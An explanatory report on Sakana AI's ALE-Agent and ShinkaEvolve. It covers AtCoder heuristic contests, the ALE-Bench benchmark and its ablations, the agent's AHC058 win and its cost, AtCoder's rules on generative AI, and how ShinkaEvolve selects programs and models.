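# Sakana AI's ALE-Agent and ShinkaEvolve in optimization and competitive programming

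## What is a heuristic programming contest, and how does ALE-Agent compete in one?

ALE-Agent is an AI agent that writes programs for hard optimization problems, such as planning delivery routes or scheduling a factory. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it and has entered it in programming contests since 2025. Sakana AI reported that the agent finished first in one of them in December 2025, ahead of 804 human contestants. ShinkaEvolve is open-source software that Sakana released in September 2025. It has language models repeatedly rewrite an existing program and keeps the versions that score better. Both systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce many candidate programs, then run them to see how good they are.

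### The contest format

ALE-Agent competes in the AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHC). AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs online programming competitions, holds 10 to 18 of these contests a year. A typical one attracts about 1,000 people, some of whom write optimization software for a living, and they all work on the same single problem. Short contests last about four hours, and long ones last one to two weeks.

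AHC problems have no known best answer. Many are NP-hard, which means in practice that no known method reliably finds the exact optimum when the problem is large. AtCoder therefore scores each program on the quality of its solutions and ranks contestants by total score, and contestants keep submitting better programs until time runs out. In most other programming contests, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics or those on Codeforces, each problem has a correct answer, a judge marks each program right or wrong, and a contestant whose program passes is finished with that problem.

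*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025), the paper that introduced ALE-Agent, uses AHC006, a delivery problem from November 2021, as its example. A courier works from an office at the center of a square city with coordinates from 0 to 800 on each side. There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a destination. The courier must choose 50 of them and find a route that begins and ends at the office and reaches each chosen restaurant before its matching destination. He can carry any number of meals at once. The distance between two points is the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap. A route of length T earns 10^8/(1000 + T) points, rounded, so a route of length 4,000 earns 20,000 points and one of length 3,900 earns 20,408. AtCoder runs each program on 100 different sets of orders and adds up the points, but a single invalid output reduces the whole submission's score to zero.

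The program has two seconds for each set of orders, which is too little time to try every possibility. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of combinations at roughly 10^200. A direct count gives about 10^228, from about 10^85 ways to choose the orders multiplied by about 10^143 permissible sequences of the 100 stops. Contestants therefore use heuristics, methods that find good solutions but not necessarily the best one.

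### How a program finds a short route

A greedy method builds a solution step by step, always taking the option that looks best at that moment. The courier starts at the office and goes to the nearest restaurant. After each stop, he goes to the nearest point that is either another restaurant or the destination of a meal he is carrying. At 50 orders he stops accepting new ones and delivers the remaining meals. This takes a tiny fraction of the two seconds and gives a usable route. But the nearest stop can be a poor choice, since a nearby restaurant's order may have to go to the far corner of the city.

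Beam search is less shortsighted because it develops many partial routes together, say 200. At each step, it extends every route in several ways and keeps the 200 most promising results. A route that looks second-rate after ten stops can therefore still turn out to be the best. Unfinished routes are hard to judge, though, because one that is short so far may still have all its long deliveries ahead.

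Simulated annealing starts with a complete route and makes many thousands of random changes to it. The program keeps any change that shortens the route. If a change lengthens the route by d, the program keeps it with probability e^(−d/t), where t, the "temperature", starts high and falls toward zero as time runs out. For a change that adds 20 to the route, that probability is 37% at a temperature of 20 and about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 2. The program accepts some bad changes early on because a search that accepted only improvements would soon reach a route that no single small change can shorten, even though much better routes exist.

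The neighborhood operations of such a search are the kinds of change it may make. For the courier, one operation swaps a chosen order for an unchosen one. Another moves a single stop to a different place in the sequence, provided the restaurant still comes before the destination. A much larger one removes ten orders at once and fills the gap greedily. Small operations are quick to evaluate because they change only a few legs of the route, but a search that uses only small operations may never leave the part of the city where it started.

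Contestants know these methods well, and in a short contest the standard ones sometimes suffice. Much of the difference in ranking then comes from how well contestants implement and tune them. Imajuku and colleagues note that overall strategy matters enormously, and that even with the right strategy, implementation details and parameter settings can change the result greatly. For example, a program that evaluates a change twice as fast can try twice as many in its two seconds.

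A contestant who writes, tests and revises a program is also searching, this time among programs. Program evolution automates this search. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes the language model as playing the role of mutation or crossover in biological evolution. ShinkaEvolve and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve are systems of this kind, and ALE-Agent is closely related.

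### ALE-Bench and its measures

AtCoder holds only about one contest a month, so testing an AI system in live contests is slow. Sakana and AtCoder therefore built ALE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 past AHC problems. Each comes with the original statement, a scoring program, a tool that draws solutions, and the ranking of the human contestants.

An AI system can run its programs on public test cases any number of times and can generate more cases itself. It submits its final program once, and the benchmark software scores it on private cases. These guard against a program that does well only on the cases used to tune it. In the full version, the private cases are those AtCoder used for its final ranking, so the software can calculate where the program would have placed. The rules forbid human help after the start and bar access to websites that mention AtCoder. The benchmark leaves out the live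 leaderboard, which gave human contestants an advantage because some can guess their rivals' approaches from it.

There is also a "lite" version with ten problems, five from short contests and five from long ones. An AHC administrator picked them to be fairly hard and varied.

AtCoder converts a contestant's rank in one contest into a number called performance, usually between 0 and 3500. A contestant's rating combines performances from many contests, and a high result raises it more than a low result lowers it. This suits human contestants because AtCoder wants them to take risks and to submit even when they expect a poor rank. Imajuku and colleagues recommend using the plain average of performances for AI systems instead. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the benchmark's results, also charts the average by default.

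Their evidence comes from o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model. After four hours of revising its programs on each problem, it earned a rating of 2104, which would put it in the top 11.8% of human contestants. Its average performance was 1520, which is only in the top 22.3%. Its rating was higher than its average because a few very strong results made up for many ordinary ones. The model reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of the problems, about the same share as people rated 1600 to 1700, while people rated 2050 to 2150 do so in 56.2% of their contests. But it reached 2400 on 5.0% of the problems, slightly more often than people with ratings near its own, who do so in 4.0% of their contests.

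All 40 problems were public before anyone tested a model on them, so a model might have seen solutions in training. Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's performance by contest date to look for a drop after its training data ended, and saw no notable change. One of them, an AHC organizer who knows the leading human solutions, also read the 12 programs from the four-hour experiment that had reached a performance of 2000, and found none similar enough to a human submission to suggest copying. That review covered only the plain models, not ALE-Agent. The comparison by date doesn't work for models whose training data run past April 2025, because every contest in the benchmark had ended by then.

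The first results come from an earlier generation of models. Of the 22 models that wrote a program without a long period of revision, only OpenAI's o3-high averaged more than 1000, while the average for people was 1260. With four hours of revision, o4-mini-high rose from 841 to 1520 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 832 to 1352.

### ALE-Agent's 2025 design

The first ALE-Agent is a scaffold around Gemini 2.5 Pro, made up of the code and prompts that control what the model is asked and how its answers are used. Gemini reads the problem statement, proposes approaches and writes the first programs from scratch. The scaffold runs each program on 50 test cases, which takes about ten seconds, and ranks the programs by a combination of their score and the share of cases with a valid output.

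It then runs a best-first search. The scaffold takes the most promising program it has not yet used as a parent and asks Gemini for 30 different revisions of it at the same time. The revisions join the pool, and the cycle repeats. Each program can be a parent only once, so the search cannot keep returning to the same one.

For each child, Gemini receives the parent program and the best program found so far, along with the test results for both. The scaffold adds one of four expert-guidance prompts, chosen at random. One is about where the program loses time and whether a different algorithm or data structure would be faster. Two are about simulated annealing, specifically how the program represents a solution and whether its neighborhood operations balance small and large moves well. The last is a suggestion to add or improve a beam search. Gemini first writes a plan without code, then has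 three turns to program it. The scaffold keeps the best of the three versions.

To see which parts mattered, Imajuku and colleagues ran reduced versions of the agent on the ten lite problems.

| Version | Average performance | Short contests | Long contests | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent, one revision at a time | 1167 | 1121 | 1213 | $7.64 |
| With expert prompts | 1264 | 1448 | 1079 | $11.12 |
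| With expert prompts and wider search | 1879 | 2285 | 1474 | $100.33 |

The base agent did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with simple repeated revision, which averaged 1198. The complete agent scored 1879, which corresponds to the top 6.8% of human contestants.

The version with expert prompts also has the three programming turns, which the base agent lacks, so the 97 extra points do not measure the effect of expert knowledge alone. They are the average of a 327-point gain on the short contests and a 134-point loss on the long ones. With five problems in each group, some of that difference may be chance.

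The last step, worth 615 points, combines a better search with about nine times the spending. Dividing the cost per problem by the cost per response gives roughly 80 responses from Gemini before the change and nearly 900 after it. Every version had four hours, and an agent that waits several minutes for each response before requesting the next cannot spend $100 in that time, so part of the benefit of a wide search is that it makes such spending possible. A fair control would run about nine single-line agents side by side and keep the best program, but the ablation has no such run. There is some reason to want one, because *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that plain repeated sampling beat a more elaborate evolutionary search on eight of the same ten problems, judged on the public cases.

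Ten problems are also too few to separate agents with similar scores. *KAPSO* (2026) reports an average of 1909.4 for a different agent, 30 points above ALE-Agent, but cautions that results from so few contests can be noisy. It points to AHC039, where ALE-Agent scored far higher than in similar short contests.

### Short contests and long ones

The complete agent averaged 2285 on problems from short contests and 1474 on problems from long ones. The base agent had no such gap and, if anything, did slightly better on the long ones. The complete agent outscored the base agent by 1164 points on the short contests and 261 on the long ones, for the same thirteenfold increase in cost.

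This is partly because ALE-Agent generates hundreds or thousands of programs in four hours, whereas Sakana AI estimates that a person might revise a program a dozen times at most. Over two weeks, people have time for deeper ideas, and the number of programs matters less. Many short contests also suit simulated annealing, which language models implement well. The agent's best program on AHC039 used it and would have placed fifth.

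The comparison is uneven, however, because ALE-Agent had four hours for every problem, including those that people had worked on for eight to fourteen days. Its average of 1474 therefore doesn't show how well it would have done with the full time.

The weaknesses Sakana listed suggest that more hours alone would not have closed the gap. The agent sometimes failed to fix bugs. It repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how long its code would take to run, and it kept refining parts of a program that contributed little to the score. It did poorly on problems that did not suit simulated annealing. It also struggled to design an algorithm by running a program, observing how it behaved and using that to decide what to try next. The version that won in December 2025 used newer models and wrote summaries of what it had learned from earlier attempts.

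### Where current models stand

Sakana has continued to test new models without ALE-Agent's search. In the simplest setting on Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026), a model makes 15 attempts and the one with the median score counts, which removes the effect of a lucky attempt. Other settings let the model revise its program over up to 16 rounds. These scores are not comparable with those from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional work also abbreviated ALE.

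Writing a valid program is no longer an obstacle. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* scores 102 models by the share of their programs that the judge accepted, and gives GPT-5.5 97.5% and Claude Fable 5 96%. The much older o4-mini-high scores 98%, so the acceptance rate is almost no guide to which model finds better solutions.

Their scores do differ, and on AHC039 the best model has passed the best human. In that problem, a program draws a polygon on a map of the sea to enclose as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The winner of the 2024 contest scored 566,997. In leaderboard entries that Liang and colleagues quoted in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra Max scored 589,508 after 16 rounds of revision, for about $60 in fees, and Claude Opus 5 scored 549,790 after 16 rounds, for $47.50. Claude Opus 5 scored 543,052 in the one-round setting for $1.80, so the extra rounds raised its score by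 about 1% at 26 times the price. AHC039 is a favorable test for AI systems, though, because it suits simulated annealing and strong solutions to it were public long before these models appeared. ALE-Agent had also done unusually well on it in 2025.

*Organon* (2026) is an agent system that starts its search from ALE-Agent's 2025 programs. It raised average performance on the ten lite problems to 2478.6, 32.2% above its starting point. The gains varied widely, even among long contests. Performance rose from 1451 to 2943 on AHC016, but only from 1186 to 1323 on AHC008.

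## How has ALE-Agent placed against human contestants, and what does its first place show?

ALE-Agent entered its first two live contests in 2025, with AtCoder's permission. It placed 154th (top 16%) in AHC046 and 21st of about 1,000 in AHC047 on May 18.

In AHC047, contestants designed a small random text generator that would write a string of a million letters. Each target word earned points in proportion to the chance that it would appear somewhere in the string. Simulated annealing has to recalculate that chance after every change to the generator, and an exact calculation is slow, so ALE-Agent's program used the Poisson approximation. If a word appears λ times on average, the chance that it appears at least once is about 1 − e^(−λ). For example, the chance is about 86% for a word that appears twice on average and 9.5% for one that appears 0.1 times. The approximation is accurate when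 an event has many opportunities to happen and is unlikely at each one, nearly independently of the others.

The agent also expanded the set of moves its annealing could make. That part of the program grew from 39 lines in the initial version to 280 in the final one. Sakana AI credits the added moves with lifting the agent from 82nd place to 21st. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's ALE AI agent cracks the top 21* reports scores of 4.9 million for the early program and 6.2 million for the final one.

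ALE-Agent kept entering contests through the rest of 2025. It often ranked highly, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*, but did not win one until AHC058 on December 14. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AHC at AtCoder, said that until then it had tended to choose the kind of solution a problem's author expected. It placed well because it implemented and tuned those solutions better than most people, especially in short contests. Sakana appears not to have published a live result for the agent since AHC058.

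### The problem in AHC058

AHC058 lasted four hours. Hiroomi Nochide of the optimization company ALGO ARTIS wrote the problem and took the idea from "idle games" such as *Antimatter Dimensions*. The aim is to have as many apples as possible after 500 turns. There are ten types of machine, each with four levels. A level-0 machine makes apples, a level-1 machine makes level-0 machines, and so on up to level 3. The player can pay to upgrade one machine per turn, and the prices differ enormously.

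Without further upgrades, the number of apples from a level-0 machine grows in proportion to time, the number from a level-1 machine with the square of time, and the number from a level-3 machine with its fourth power. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of which type to build up and when to start.

In *AHC 058 解説* ("AHC058 explained"), itigo (2025), who writes under his contest name, worked through six solutions and gave the rank each would have earned.

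| Solution | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy method | 454,913,997 | 680th |
| Simulated annealing | 828,003,211 | 46th |
| Stronger greedy method | 831,401,060 | 31st |
| Stronger greedy method, then annealing | 843,057,477 | 12th |
| Beam search | 844,045,589 | 10th |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846,332,397 | 5th |

Annealing alone times the upgrades well but chooses machine types poorly. The most productive types are expensive, and a search that changes one purchase at a time cannot easily switch to them.

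The stronger greedy method deals with this by choosing the type first. It tries every combination of a type to concentrate on and a starting level. For each combination, it makes whichever upgrades bring the starting purchase soonest, then puts everything into the chosen type. A longer version also tries every intermediate target. Annealing can then improve the details of the best plan. Nochide and Iwata expected strong contestants to work in these two stages, finding a good overall plan and then refining it.

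Small differences in score had a large effect on rank near the top. Beam search followed by annealing scored only 2.2% more than annealing alone but ranked 41 places higher.

### How ALE-Agent won

ALE-Agent made its first submission two hours into the contest and immediately took first place. It then competed for the lead with a contestant called yosupo, regained it after about two and a half hours and held it to the end.

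The winning program also started with a greedy plan and refined it by simulated annealing. It ran its greedy method with varying parameters and some randomness to produce a range of plans. The method included a rule called "virtual power", which values a machine that is not yet running as if it were. A greedy method that counted only current production would give no value to preparing for such a machine, however much it might produce later.

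The annealing stage had the usual small moves, such as changing one step of the 500-step plan or swapping two steps. It also had three kinds of large move, which used a greedy method to rebuild much of the plan at once. A large move can shift investment from one type of machine to another without passing through the poor plans in between. Sakana AI analyzed the final program and found that the large moves had contributed significantly to the score. The program also simulated production quickly, using precomputed tables and skipping redundant calculations, so it could try more plans in the time allowed.

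Sakana describes this as a novel algorithm that beat the setters' intended solution, and as proof that AI is capable of original scientific discovery. The agent did beat the intended solution, but so did at least three human contestants, since Nochide's best version of that solution would have placed fifth. Iwata also said that yosupo's program, like the agent's, escaped from poor solutions by making large changes to the plan. To him, the agent's advantage seemed to come from the varied greedy method it used to rebuild the plan. The approach surprised the people who set the problem, but "scientific discovery" is an overstatement because a human contestant had the same central idea during the same four hours.

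Nochide had expected the problem to be hard for language models because he thought a good greedy method required insight from experiments. He was stunned by the result and wondered how the agent had found its annealing method. But when he read the logs, he did not find that kind of insight, and he noted that people still did better on the greedy part. He attributed the win to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with the models' reasoning.

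Sakana chose and published both comments. Iwata is also not a neutral judge, since he and two AtCoder colleagues wrote the ALE-Bench paper with Imajuku and others at Sakana. Still, both comments are specific about what the agent did, and Nochide's includes a criticism.

### The redesigned agent and its cost

The agent that won AHC058 differed considerably from the one Sakana had tested on ALE-Bench. It used two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It generated many programs in parallel, had the models summarize what the results showed, and used those summaries to write the next programs. The first ALE-Agent had no such summaries, so it did not necessarily apply a lesson from one line of attempts to the others.

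The published logs contain some of these summaries. In one, the agent compared the production of machines to compound interest. In others, it worked out faster ways to calculate production or observed that the initial strategy made a large difference to the final score.

During the 240-minute contest, the agent made 4,773 model calls, about 20 a minute, with 2,654 to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro. The run cost about $1,300 in total. Model fees made up roughly $1,000 of that, or about 21 cents a call. The winning run made about five times as many calls as the complete 2025 agent had made per problem on ALE-Bench, and spent about ten times as much on model fees.

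So many things changed at once that the result cannot show which of them mattered. Sakana AI acknowledges this and calls it an important question for future research. It suspects that the number of calls, the expert knowledge in the prompts and the summaries all helped. Running the agent several times on the same problem with the summaries and several times without them, using the same models and number of calls, could test whether the summaries helped, but Sakana's account of the contest includes no such comparison.

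### Does the win put ALE-Agent level with top experts?

In its announcement, Sakana says that AI agents "can now match or exceed" top human experts in complex tasks requiring extended reasoning. That is true for AHC058, where the agent finished ahead of everyone else who entered, on a problem that neither it nor its models could have seen before. This result is better evidence than a high score on old contest problems.

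ALE-Agent's wider record is less impressive than its first place. Sakana calculated a virtual rating of 2592 for the agent, which would place it 66th among active AtCoder users, even though ratings tend to overstate the ability of AI systems. In the same announcement, Sakana says that AI does not always match top people and that it wants to make the agent more consistent. A contestant who enters often and sometimes does very well can win a contest without being the strongest in the field.

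These results also come from a four-hour contest, the format in which the agent's speed helps most. Sakana lists handling tasks that last several days or more as a goal for future versions.

The human contestants also had to follow rules that did not apply to the agent. Since AHC049, AtCoder had banned them from using scripts to generate large numbers of programs with AI and select the best, for example by sending the same request 100 times and comparing the results (AtCoder, 2025). ALE-Agent works in much this way, but it took part by special permission. Contestants could still ask a chatbot for ideas, have it write code from a description or use it to fix bugs, so some of the 804 people the agent beat may have had considerable AI help.

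The rules came partly from Sakana's own work. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) called them a preventive measure, prompted by recent research on how powerful mass generation could be in short contests. Sakana AI says AtCoder drew up new rules in cooperation with it, based on its study. AtCoder was worried about a "pay-to-win" contest in which money and computing power would affect the results, a concern illustrated by a $1,300 bill for one afternoon.

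### OpenAI at the World Tour Finals

Sakana compares its win with OpenAI's second place at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a much smaller event held in Tokyo for about a dozen of the world's best contestants. Sakana dates the match to August in its post, but it took place in July. ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* (2025) reproduces a July 16 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, congratulating the winner.

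Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, won. The ten-hour contest had one optimization problem. OpenAI's model, which was comparable to o3, worked without human help and led for much of the contest before Psyho overtook it. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion for Psyho and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of around 9.5%. The model finished ahead of every other human finalist.

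That second place is arguably as strong a result as ALE-Agent's first. OpenAI's model competed only against elite contestants, in a match more than twice as long. AHC058 had far more entrants, but anyone could enter. The placings do not show which system was better, because the two used models from different generations and never worked on the same problem under the same conditions.

The 2026 finals were much more one-sided. The heuristic contest ran over two days, with no submissions accepted overnight. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", to a contestant who beat OpenAI's agent and finished first, but no one earned it. The organizers had picked a problem meant to favor people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but Psyho said that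 OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the agent's score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

OpenAI also won the algorithm division, in which problems have exact answers. Its system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that no human finalist solved. It scored 8,300 points and the runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The fourth problem took it about three hours, and the fifth took longer. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division.

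The 2026 heuristic result is much stronger evidence than AHC058 that AI can beat the best people at this kind of programming. The opponents were the world's leading contestants, they had two days, and the problem was supposed to suit them. But the result came from OpenAI's system, so it cannot be credited to ALE-Agent's design. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system in the algorithm division as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with only a small scaffold for using more computing power. If the heuristic system was similar, a strong enough model may need little of the specialized scaffolding that Sakana built.

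### Press coverage and AtCoder's response

Some press reports claimed more for the AHC058 win than Sakana did. In the Azernews article *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, Aliyeva (2026) wrote that the agent had outperformed 804 professional programmers, but Sakana says only that the entrants include experts from industry. A trade article, *Why Sakana AI’s big win is a big deal*, suggested from the result that agents may soon optimize themselves within companies' software and workflows. However, in AHC058 the agent had an exact score to aim for and could test programs without limit, and few business tasks offer both.

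When contestants registered for AHC059, the next contest, AtCoder asked for their views on its AI rules. Those rules did not allow contestants to have an AI system write a program, run it on test cases and improve it. By the summer of 2026 they had become hard to apply, because ordinary chatbots had begun to do this without being told to. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) noted that users could not easily tell what such a service was doing internally.

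AtCoder then banned almost all use of generative AI in short contests, starting with AHC070 on August 29, 2026. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explained that current systems could develop, program and improve a solution from the problem statement alone, leaving less for the contestant to do. It also repeated the concern that more expensive AI plans would give contestants an advantage. Contestants may still use specified prompts to translate the problem statement or to convert the contest's tools into another programming language. They may also use approved code-completion features, because heuristic programs are long and those features do little reasoning about the problem.

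AtCoder plans to split its long contests into a division for people working without generative AI and another for people using it, but its announcement gives no starting date. AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposes that both groups work on the same problem and appear in the same standings, but have separate ratings. Even the division with AI would exclude automated systems built for these contests, and the proposal names ALE-Agent as an example. AtCoder would exclude them because it wants the AHC to remain a contest in which people solve problems rather than one in building AI systems.

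AtCoder does not expect to keep tightening the rules forever, because it thinks writing large programs without AI will become increasingly unusual. It is considering an official AI service that would be the only AI permitted during a contest and would give every contestant the same model and the same fixed allowance.

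## How does ShinkaEvolve improve a program, and what has it improved?

ShinkaEvolve starts from a program that already works and tries to raise its score, whereas ALE-Agent starts from a problem statement and has to finish before the contest ends. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) applied it to a geometry puzzle, an agent for solving math problems, ten contest programs and a formula for training language models. A team in another programming contest used ShinkaEvolve to speed up its own solver.

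### One cycle of the search

The user supplies a starting program and a script that scores it. Comments in the program mark the part the models may change. ShinkaEvolve copies the program to several "islands", separate subpopulations that develop in parallel, so that one early success does not take over the whole search. Most of the 2025 experiments used two islands. Each pass through the cycle is called a generation and normally yields one new program. In the experiment on contest programs, a tenth of an island's programs could move to another island every ten generations, though never its best one.

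ShinkaEvolve begins each cycle by picking an island at random. From that island, it draws a parent program to change and several other programs as examples, some chosen for their high scores and others at random.

ShinkaEvolve then picks a language model from a list and prompts it to change the parent. Usually it requests an edit, in which the model quotes passages of code and supplies replacements. Sometimes it requests a complete rewrite, and occasionally it supplies a second program for the model to combine with the parent. For the contest programs, the chances of these were 60%, 30% and 10%. If a reply alters code outside the markers or does not fit the program, ShinkaEvolve sends the model the error and prompts it again.

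Before running a new program, ShinkaEvolve checks whether it is nearly a copy of an old one. An embedding model turns each program's code into a list of numbers, and similar code produces similar lists. If the similarity to any program on the island exceeds 0.95, where 1 means identical, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and ShinkaEvolve discards the program if it isn't. Because the program has already been generated, the check saves only the computation needed to run it. That saving ranges from trivial, for a program that runs in a second, to large, for one that trains a neural network. The check also keeps the archive from filling up with copies.

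ShinkaEvolve runs each program that passes and gives it a fitness score. The scoring script can also return other measurements and written comments, which later models receive alongside the code. It then updates its record of how well each model has done. Every ten generations, or every five for the contest programs, another model reviews the recent attempts and writes up to five recommendations to add to the prompt. The version of ALE-Agent that won AHC058 kept similar summaries.

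### Choosing a parent

A search that always changes the best program can get stuck, because every new program is then a variation on the same idea. ShinkaEvolve's main rule therefore considers both how good a program is and how often it has already served as a parent:

weight = sigmoid(λ × (fitness − median fitness)) × 1/(1 + offspring)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0, so the first factor is 0.5 for a program of median fitness. The constant λ controls how much fitness matters, and Lange and colleagues set it to 10. "Offspring" is the number of programs already made from the program being weighted. A program's probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

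For three programs with fitness 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is 1.0 and the calculation runs as follows.

| Fitness | Offspring | Sigmoid factor | Offspring factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.38 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.22 |

The best program is the least likely to be chosen because it already has four offspring. If none of the three programs had offspring, the best would have a probability of 0.49 and the weakest 0.18. A promising new program is therefore chosen often at first, then less often as its offspring accumulate.

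With a fixed λ, the rule's effect depends on how much the programs differ in fitness. If they differ by only a thousandth, the sigmoid gives them all about 0.5, and selection depends almost entirely on offspring counts. If they differ by thousands of points, programs above the median get almost exactly 1 and those below it almost exactly 0, so how far a program is above the median hardly matters. The published formula does not rescale fitness, so anyone using it as written would have to choose the units or λ carefully.

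ShinkaEvolve also offers a rule based on rank, which avoids this problem. The probability of choosing a program is proportional to rank^(−α), with the best program ranked 1. All programs are equally likely to be chosen when α is 0, and the best one is nearly always chosen when α is large.

### Choosing a model

The models on the list differ in price and ability, and the most useful one may change as the search goes on. ShinkaEvolve rewards a model for each program it proposes:

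reward = exp(max(gain, 0)) − 1

The gain is the new program's fitness minus the fitness of its parent or of the starting program, whichever is higher. Late in a search most programs are good, so measuring from the parent keeps a model from getting credit for quality that its proposal inherited.

Because of the exponential, one large gain earns more reward than many small gains that add up to the same improvement. A single gain of 1 earns 1.72, while ten gains of 0.1 earn only 1.05 in total. A change that makes the program worse earns 0, however bad it is. A model that usually fails but occasionally makes a big advance can therefore earn more than one that makes steady small improvements. The difference almost disappears when the gains are small, since one gain of 0.1 earns 0.105 and ten gains of 0.01 earn 0.101 in total.

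ShinkaEvolve rescales these rewards according to those it has seen so far, then chooses a model using a method based on UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing among options whose rewards are unknown. UCB1 adds a bonus to each model's average reward that is larger for models tried less often, so ShinkaEvolve will try a model again even if it did badly in its first few attempts.

### Improving ALE-Agent's contest programs

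Lange and colleagues took ALE-Agent's best program for each of the ten ALE-Bench lite problems and ran ShinkaEvolve on it for 50 generations. They used the score on the public test cases as fitness and submitted the best evolved program to the private cases.

Average performance rose by about 44 points, or 2.3%, from ALE-Agent's 1879 to 1923.5. More than half of the gain came from AHC039, the fishing problem, where performance rose from 2880 to 3140. That would have moved the program from fifth place to second had it been in the contest. Performance on the other nine problems rose by an average of about 20 points.

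ALE-Agent's program for AHC039 used simulated annealing and stored the fish in a kd-tree, which repeatedly divides the map so that a program can find the fish in an area without checking all of them. ShinkaEvolve made the tree also store how many mackerel and sardines each part of the map contains, so the program can add up whole parts instead of counting individual fish. ShinkaEvolve also added a way to change the polygon, called a "targeted edge move". It picks a fish on the wrong side of the boundary, such as a mackerel outside the polygon, and moves the nearest edge to put the fish on the right side. This move is less likely to be wasted than a purely random one.

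ShinkaEvolve made more extensive changes to the program for AHC025. The task is to divide items of unknown weight into groups as equal in weight as possible, using a fixed number of weighings on a balance scale. ShinkaEvolve improved how the program estimates weights and eventually replaced its simulated annealing with greedy moves and a local search.

But AHC025 was unusual. Lange and colleagues found that most changes stayed close to ALE-Agent's original algorithm, even though the best human solutions suggested that many of the programs could improve a lot. They saw this as a possible sign of overfitting to the starting program. *Organon* later started from ALE-Agent's programs too and gained 32.2%, so much larger improvements were possible, at least with its models and budget.

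The search method may partly explain this. Most requests were for edits, with instructions to make targeted improvements and not to rewrite the program. A new algorithm also has to compete with a program that ALE-Agent has already tuned. If its first version scores well below the median, ShinkaEvolve will seldom choose it as a parent, so the algorithm may never get the tuning it needs.

Duplicate rejection was off in these runs, since the settings that Lange and colleagues list for ALE-Bench include no embedding model, similarity threshold or novelty judge. The 2.3% gain is therefore not evidence that this feature helps. The gain also does not show how much the evolutionary search contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the starting programs, and the models used to improve them included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which might have found some of the same improvements without an evolutionary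 search.

The gain does not seem to come from tuning the programs to the public cases. When Lange and colleagues took the five programs with the best public scores for each problem and kept the one that did best on the private cases, the average rose only to 1927.0. If the public scores had been a poor guide, one of the other four programs would often have done much better than the top public scorer.

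### The ICFP programming contest

ShinkaEvolve's best-known practical use was in the September 2025 programming contest of the International Conference on Functional Programming (ICFP). The contest lasts 72 hours, and teams can be any size and use any tools, including AI. Takuya Akiba, a research scientist at Sakana AI, used ShinkaEvolve as a member of Team Unagi, which finished first.

The task was to map a maze of hexagonal rooms, each with six doors and a label from 0 to 3, using as few queries as possible. For each query, according to Team Unagi's code repository, a team chose a sequence of doors in advance and then saw only the labels of the rooms along the way. Many rooms shared a label, so a team could not tell directly whether it had returned to a room or entered a new one.

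Team Unagi turned the clues into a SAT problem, in which a solver looks for true or false values that make a logical formula true. The formula described every maze consistent with the labels, so a solution was a possible map. The same clues can be written as a formula in many ways, and the choice can determine whether the solver takes seconds or hours. One team member had written a good version by hand, but it was slow on large mazes.

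Akiba gave ShinkaEvolve the Rust code that produced the formula and used the solver's running time as the fitness to minimize. The search ran 320 trials and cost about $60. The running time fell from 127 seconds to 13 on a 24-room maze and from 2.86 seconds to 0.44 on an 18-room maze. Solving 30-room mazes, which had been impractical, became practical.

The most important change was to introduce auxiliary variables, extra true-or-false statements that help the solver without adding information about the maze. The original formula described connections door by door, with statements such as "door 1 of room A connects to door 2 of room B". ShinkaEvolve added statements of the form "door 1 of room A leads to room B". In a maze with 24 rooms and 144 doors, each door has 144 possible partners, counting itself, but can lead to only 24 rooms.

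The solver can therefore determine which rooms connect before it determines which doors connect. The labels also depend only on the room a door leads to, not on the door at the other end.

The human team members chose the SAT approach, wrote the first formula, decided what to measure, and built the testing tools and the other parts of the entry. They also understood the new variable well enough to apply the same idea by hand in a solver for different problems. Akiba describes this as a division of labor in which people set the strategy and AI searches intensively within it.

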